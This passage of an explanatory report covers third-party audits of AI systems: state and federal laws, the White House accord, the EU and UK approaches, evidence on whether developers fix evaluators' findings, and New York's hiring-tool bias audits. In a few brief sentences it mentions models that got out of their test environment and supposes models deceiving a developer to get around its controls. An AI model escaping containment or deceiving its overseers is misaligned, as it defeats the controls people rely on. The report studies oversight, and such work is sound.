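In July, a California Assembly analysis described a version of the bill that would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. The final law has no such commission.

Developers may still want an audit because of a clause about lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under the agency's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A company might pay for an audit hoping to persuade a jury that it took care. This could encourage good audits, or lenient ones that look good in court, depending on how closely judges and juries examine the audits.

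The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody can sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A team that a developer hires only to attack its model may therefore fall outside the definition.

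Registered auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or personal relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Qualified accountants are exempt from some of the rules because they already answer to their own board.

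An earlier draft of AB 1405 would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company, and barred them from auditing an employer they had left within the previous year. The final version bans job-seeking only during the audit. An auditor could therefore join the company soon afterward, and one who hopes to do so still has a reason to go easy on it.

Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether the state should develop a framework for independent verification organisations (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission must consider existing standards, ways of checking whether safeguards work, other states' practices and the likely cost. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) budgets $25,000 for the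 work.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the Virginia law as an instruction to recommend legislation for licensing auditors. The law's wording is weaker and allows the commission to conclude that a framework isn't worthwhile. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on such measures, expects a bill in early 2027.

### Federal bills

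As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to undergo outside audits. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Under these proposals, officials could act on what evaluators inside companies found, which would address Julie Andersen Hill's objection that such evaluators can't stop anything.

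None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In Illinois, the emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to the state law, and a developer that complies with it would then satisfy the state law. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits and incident reporting at least roughly as strict as the state's. A voluntary agreement without audit standards would be unlikely to qualify.

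### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an accord in which AI companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. It released an executive order on what it calls "super intelligence" at the same time. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented the accord as evidence that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

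The accord originally had no dates for these steps. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
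| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The pledges are voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan notes, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

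The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to finish the internal standards for the controls those auditors will examine. An auditor could use that month to criticise a weak draft, but if it helped write the standards, it would later be judging its own work.

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, had already pointed out a larger gap: the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the auditors' work.

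Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring it business and keep out less established competitors. Her criticism of the accord still holds up well when the accord is compared with the Illinois law, which at least bans financial interests and fees that depend on the result. As she describes it, the accord would not stop a company from hiring as its auditor the firm that designed its controls.

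She also warns that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each know only part of the job. A frontier developer might satisfy the accord by hiring an accounting firm that has never tested a model, or a research group that has never audited an organisation.

### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

Britain has focused on developing competent auditors rather than requiring companies to use them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, identifies obstacles to a good market in AI assurance, including uneven quality, a shortage of skills and auditors' difficulty getting information from developers.

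The government planned to bring together professional bodies and other experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for auditors, and to set out what information auditors should expect to receive. This work could later support professional certification or a register. The roadmap put standards for individual professionals ahead of accreditation for firms, because an accreditation body needs agreed methods to judge a firm against. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance tools and techniques.

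California and Britain are therefore building an auditing profession first, while Illinois will require companies to have outside audits starting in 2028. Building the profession first reduces the risk of forcing companies to buy worthless audits. But when audits are optional, firms have less reason to train auditors, and developers have less reason to open their files. The Illinois requirement creates demand for auditors, and MultiState points out that the delay leaves time to build expertise. If expertise is still scarce when the requirement takes effect, companies will have to choose among inexperienced firms.

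Neither approach solves the problem of measurement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build. A state can register an auditor long before anyone can reliably test whether a model would help an attacker.

### Which kinds of audit do these rules require?

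Most of the rules call for a preventive audit or something close to it.

| Regime | Preventive | Functional | Validation | Corrective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notified body | Yes | Yes, against the Act and the technical documentation | Partly, for the purpose the provider states | No |
| EU AI Act, provider's own assessment | No outside audit | No outside audit | No outside audit | No outside audit |
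| EU code of practice | Outside evaluations that could support one | Outside tests of capabilities and safeguards | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Not required | No | Only a review of departures from the rules |
| California, Virginia and Britain | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |
| White House accord | Promised but undefined | Possibly, if the auditor tests the controls | No | No |

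Illinois goes beyond a typical preventive audit because it requires audits every year. From the second audit on, auditors can examine 12 months of records and judge whether a control worked in practice, as well as whether it was well designed.

Validation gets less attention. The EU requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider the setting where people will use it, so a notified body can ask whether the training data suit that setting. But the notified body assesses the purpose the provider wrote down and doesn't visit each customer. Even if hiring tools needed a certificate from a notified body, the certificate might cover "shortlisting applicants for healthcare employers" without anyone having tested the tool with the hospital group's own website, recruiters and cut-off.

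The biggest gap in these requirements is in corrective audits. Under the AI Act, a provider must report and investigate a serious incident with a high-risk system. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. Officials can investigate too, but the provider doesn't have to hire an independent investigator.

Illinois gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls and that deception had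 materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, OpenAI could have had its own staff investigate.

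## Do outside audits change what developers do?

An outside audit can find a fault, lead the developer to fix it, or deter the developer from creating faults. Each effect needs different evidence. A published report is enough to show that an auditor found a fault, but someone has to test the system again to show that the developer fixed it. Deterrence is the hardest to measure, because an auditor who finds no fault can't tell whether the developer removed one before the audit or the system never had one. Researchers need to compare audited companies with similar ones that faced weaker audits or none, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

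Outsiders do find faults, but they see less than developers do. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. Developers had carried out 68% of these evaluations themselves.

### The Belfer Center study

The best evidence on whether frontier developers act on outside findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published in November 2026. They collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, then looked for public evidence of how companies had responded. Most of the reports were evaluations rather than full audits.

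| Step | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Evaluations of frontier AI published between March 2023 and August 2026 | 449 |
| Findings | Separate findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | Test results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Significant risks | Findings that met criteria the researchers had set in advance | 179 |
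| Documented responses | Significant risks for which the company had published a specific and proportionate response | 25 |

The other 154 significant-risk findings, or 86.0%, had no such response.

A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the developer publicly described it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Suppose an evaluator shows that a model will explain how to culture a dangerous virus if the user writes in Welsh. An announcement that the developer has extended its biology filter to Welsh because of the evaluator's report would count, but a statement that it "continues to strengthen its safeguards" would not.

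Governments responded even less firmly. The researchers found that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but took binding action in only one case.

### What the 86% figure can't show

From the published figures alone, the share of serious findings that companies acted on could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. A developer might fix a fault without announcing it, perhaps because describing the new safeguard would help attackers, or might fix several faults in one update without crediting anyone.

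Some findings may not have needed a separate fix. A company might have been about to retire the model or had good reason to think another safeguard already dealt with the problem. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the most recent findings before the study came out.

The count of 25 could also be too high because a company can describe a repair that doesn't work. For example, OpenAI's first repair after its models got out of their test environment would have seemed to work for about two days.

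The study also starts from published reports, so it may miss faults that testers report privately and developers fix before release, as happened with ChatGPT Agent. Private reporting may well get better results, since the company can act before attackers learn of the fault. But outsiders usually learn of private reports only if the company or the tester discloses them.

The study is therefore good evidence that the public can't check what happened to most serious findings, but much weaker evidence about how many remain unfixed. Developers could make this easier to check, with little effort, by publishing a list of outside findings and the status of each, such as "fixed", "disputed" or "risk accepted". Where details would help an attacker, the entry could name just the type of fault and the outside team that re-tested it.

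### How other industries follow up

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently.

Drug inspection combines these mechanisms. When inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration find problems at a factory, they give the company a written list. The company normally replies within 15 working days with its plan for correcting them. If the reply is inadequate, the agency can send a public warning letter, and inspectors can return to check whether the company carried out the plan.

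A frontier developer usually doesn't have to respond to an outside evaluator's finding by a set date or let the evaluator test a fix. If developers had to respond, outsiders could at least tell whether a developer had quietly fixed a fault or done nothing.

The comparison is an argument by analogy, because nobody has tried the full set of mechanisms on frontier developers. Drug inspectors also have decades of agreed standards to apply, which AI evaluators lack.

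### When auditors named the companies

The best-known case of developers improving their products after bad publicity involved an audit of face analysis software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, could guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test used pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries, and the products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

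For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

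All three companies named in the first audit released new versions of their products within seven months. The products' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, mostly because they got better at recognising women with darker skin.

This suggests that being named made the companies act, but it doesn't prove it. The first round didn't include Amazon and Kairos, so they might have improved too, from an even worse start. The named companies may have been planning updates anyway. They improved most on the group the audit highlighted, which makes coincidence less likely, although that group also had the most room for improvement. Both rounds used the same photographs, so the products may have improved less on other faces.

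The commentary in Communications of the ACM on a later version of the paper credits the original audit with giving developers, companies and regulators a way to look for at least one kind of bias. But improving the software's accuracy did not settle whether the police should use it. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its own product for a year. The audits had given campaigners useful numbers, but the protests make it hard to tell how much the audits contributed to these decisions.

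Ojewale and colleagues note that early outside audits of facial recognition and criminal risk tools fuelled advocacy and sometimes led to changes in the systems, while other audits failed to hold anyone accountable. They catalogued 390 tools for auditors and found many for measuring systems but far fewer for communicating results or campaigning for change.

### New York City's bias audit law

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race or ethnicity, or how often it scores them above the median, then compares the groups' rates using impact ratios. The employer must publish a summary of the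 audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. Lawmakers hoped that publicity would lead employers to choose fairer tools and let applicants avoid the worst ones.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrides a conclusion reached by other means. If the hospital group were in New York, the law would cover its CV-screening system because the group plans to reject every CV that scores below 60. Another hospital could use the same software, give the score slightly less weight than work experience, and conclude that it needed no audit. Applicants could not easily check whether the hospital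 really weighted the score that way.

### How many employers published an audit?

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report.

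These low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. If the students found no audit on an employer's website, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover it, or might have put the report where it was hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who don't. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The employers in the sample also mostly hired graduates of one university, so the results may not hold for shops or restaurants.

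In a companion study, several auditors told researchers that employers had paid for audits of tools the city's law covered, then declined to post the results. The employers' lawyers may have thought that publishing evidence of bias would be riskier than breaking the law.

The penalty helps explain this. At $1,500 a day, a year-long violation could cost up to $547,500. If the city caught only one violator in 100, the expected cost would be about $5,500, while a discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost far more.

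The published results look suspiciously good. The reports that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.80. In the companion study, people who worked in auditing said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Employers with good results may have been more willing to publish them.

### What did the audits contain?

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This is consistent with the earlier result, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be below 0.80 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

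The audits had several serious weaknesses:

- **Invented data.** Auditors could use test data if an employer had too few real applicants. Some used scores that a computer program had generated at random. Random scores treat every group alike on average, so they show nothing about the tool.
- **Other employers' applicants.** The law allows auditors to pool data from companies that use the same tool. Readers often couldn't tell how many of the applicants, if any, had applied to the employer that posted the audit.
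- **Missing information about applicants.** In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several, the applicants with missing details far outnumbered those with complete ones.

Missing demographic data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 340 of 1,000 in group B, for an impact ratio of 0.85. Another 300 applicants didn't state their group. If all 300 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them, group B's selection rate would be 340 out of 1,300, and the ratio would fall to 0.65. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.23.

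Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

### How well did the city enforce the law?

The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law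 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as auditor independence and data quality. Neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints and use more technical experts, but declined to research why so few people complained or to investigate all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

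Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, more money and more staff. The law firm's warning covers the department's work as a whole, so it is only weak evidence that hiring audits will get more attention.

The law changed some employers' behavior, though perhaps not as its supporters intended. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools altogether, even without enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it still used them, but not for jobs in New York. Applicants benefit only if the recruiters who replace the software are less biased, and the law doesn't require audits of recruiters.

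### Do weak audits give false comfort?

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives customers and regulators a reason to stop asking questions. Ojewale and colleagues use the term "audit washing" for audits that create false assurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

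In New York, one vendor wrote that its bias audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" its tests even when it lacked demographic details for most of the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result.

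The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* extends the criticism to frontier models. It argues that evaluators let companies continue until somebody proves a system is dangerous, when companies should have to prove it is safe. The essay is right that testing can't prove a model safe, and the UK AI Security Institute says its own evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. But it is up to lawmakers to set the burden of proof, and a regulator that required proof of safety would still need people who could test the developer's evidence.

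Supporters of limited audits reply that auditors have to start somewhere, and that early work builds methods and records. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI writes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and recommends better designs based on its experience since then. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how METR carried out the first assessment from inside a frontier developer in March 2026, and suggests using this and later pilots to develop an established practice.

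Despite its weaknesses, New York's law also left a useful record. Researchers could expose the random scores and missing applicants only because some employers had to publish their audits, and the comptroller could then show that the city had missed problems in the same audits. Publication let outsiders see how poor the audits were, though it may not have made the tools less biased.

Even this record was easily lost. Some employers erased the previous year's results by posting each new audit at the same web address. The city kept no central collection, so researchers had to save their own copies, and one report was taken down before they had archived it.

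The reply is therefore convincing for audits that publish their methods and data, since outsiders can find the mistakes and later auditors can learn from them. It is weak for private audits that publish only a claim of success. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the New York law, warn that keeping results private can make auditing "toothless" because companies then feel little pressure to change.

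There is little direct evidence about how many people weak audits mislead. Job applicants probably rarely read the audits, since even trained students struggled to find them. Weak audits are more likely to mislead employers choosing software, because vendors use the results in their marketing.

### What did the successful cases have in common?

Companies changed their behaviour most clearly when the auditor gave them a specific fault they could reproduce. Microsoft's engineers knew which group their product misidentified and how often, and OpenAI's engineers received working attacks on ChatGPT Agent. An employer that reads an impact ratio based on ten other companies' applicants learns much less about what to fix.

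Raji and Buolamwini also repeated the face analysis test, and engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the pollution readings. A company that expects a second test can't rely on a reassuring statement. In New York, by contrast, only about half of the 25 audit reports that researchers found from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, even though the law requires an audit every year.

Delay also carried risks for some of those audited. The face analysis companies appeared in a public ranking beside their competitors, the Gujarat plants faced a regulator that could punish them, and OpenAI had a launch approaching. New York's law, by contrast, gave some employers a reason to stay silent, because they faced a small chance of a fine if they published nothing and a possible lawsuit if they published a bad result.

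The repairs also fit fairly well with the companies' business, because more accurate face analysis is easier to sell. A developer may resist much harder if an audit shows that it should withdraw a profitable product, or delay a model while its competitors go ahead.

These conditions come from only a few cases, and researchers are more likely to write about an audit that worked. The Gujarat experiment is the only one that assigned companies at random. A better test for frontier AI would compare the 25 findings that have a documented response with the 154 that do not, checking whether the evaluators had supplied a reproducible attack, promised a second test, or reported the fault before a launch.
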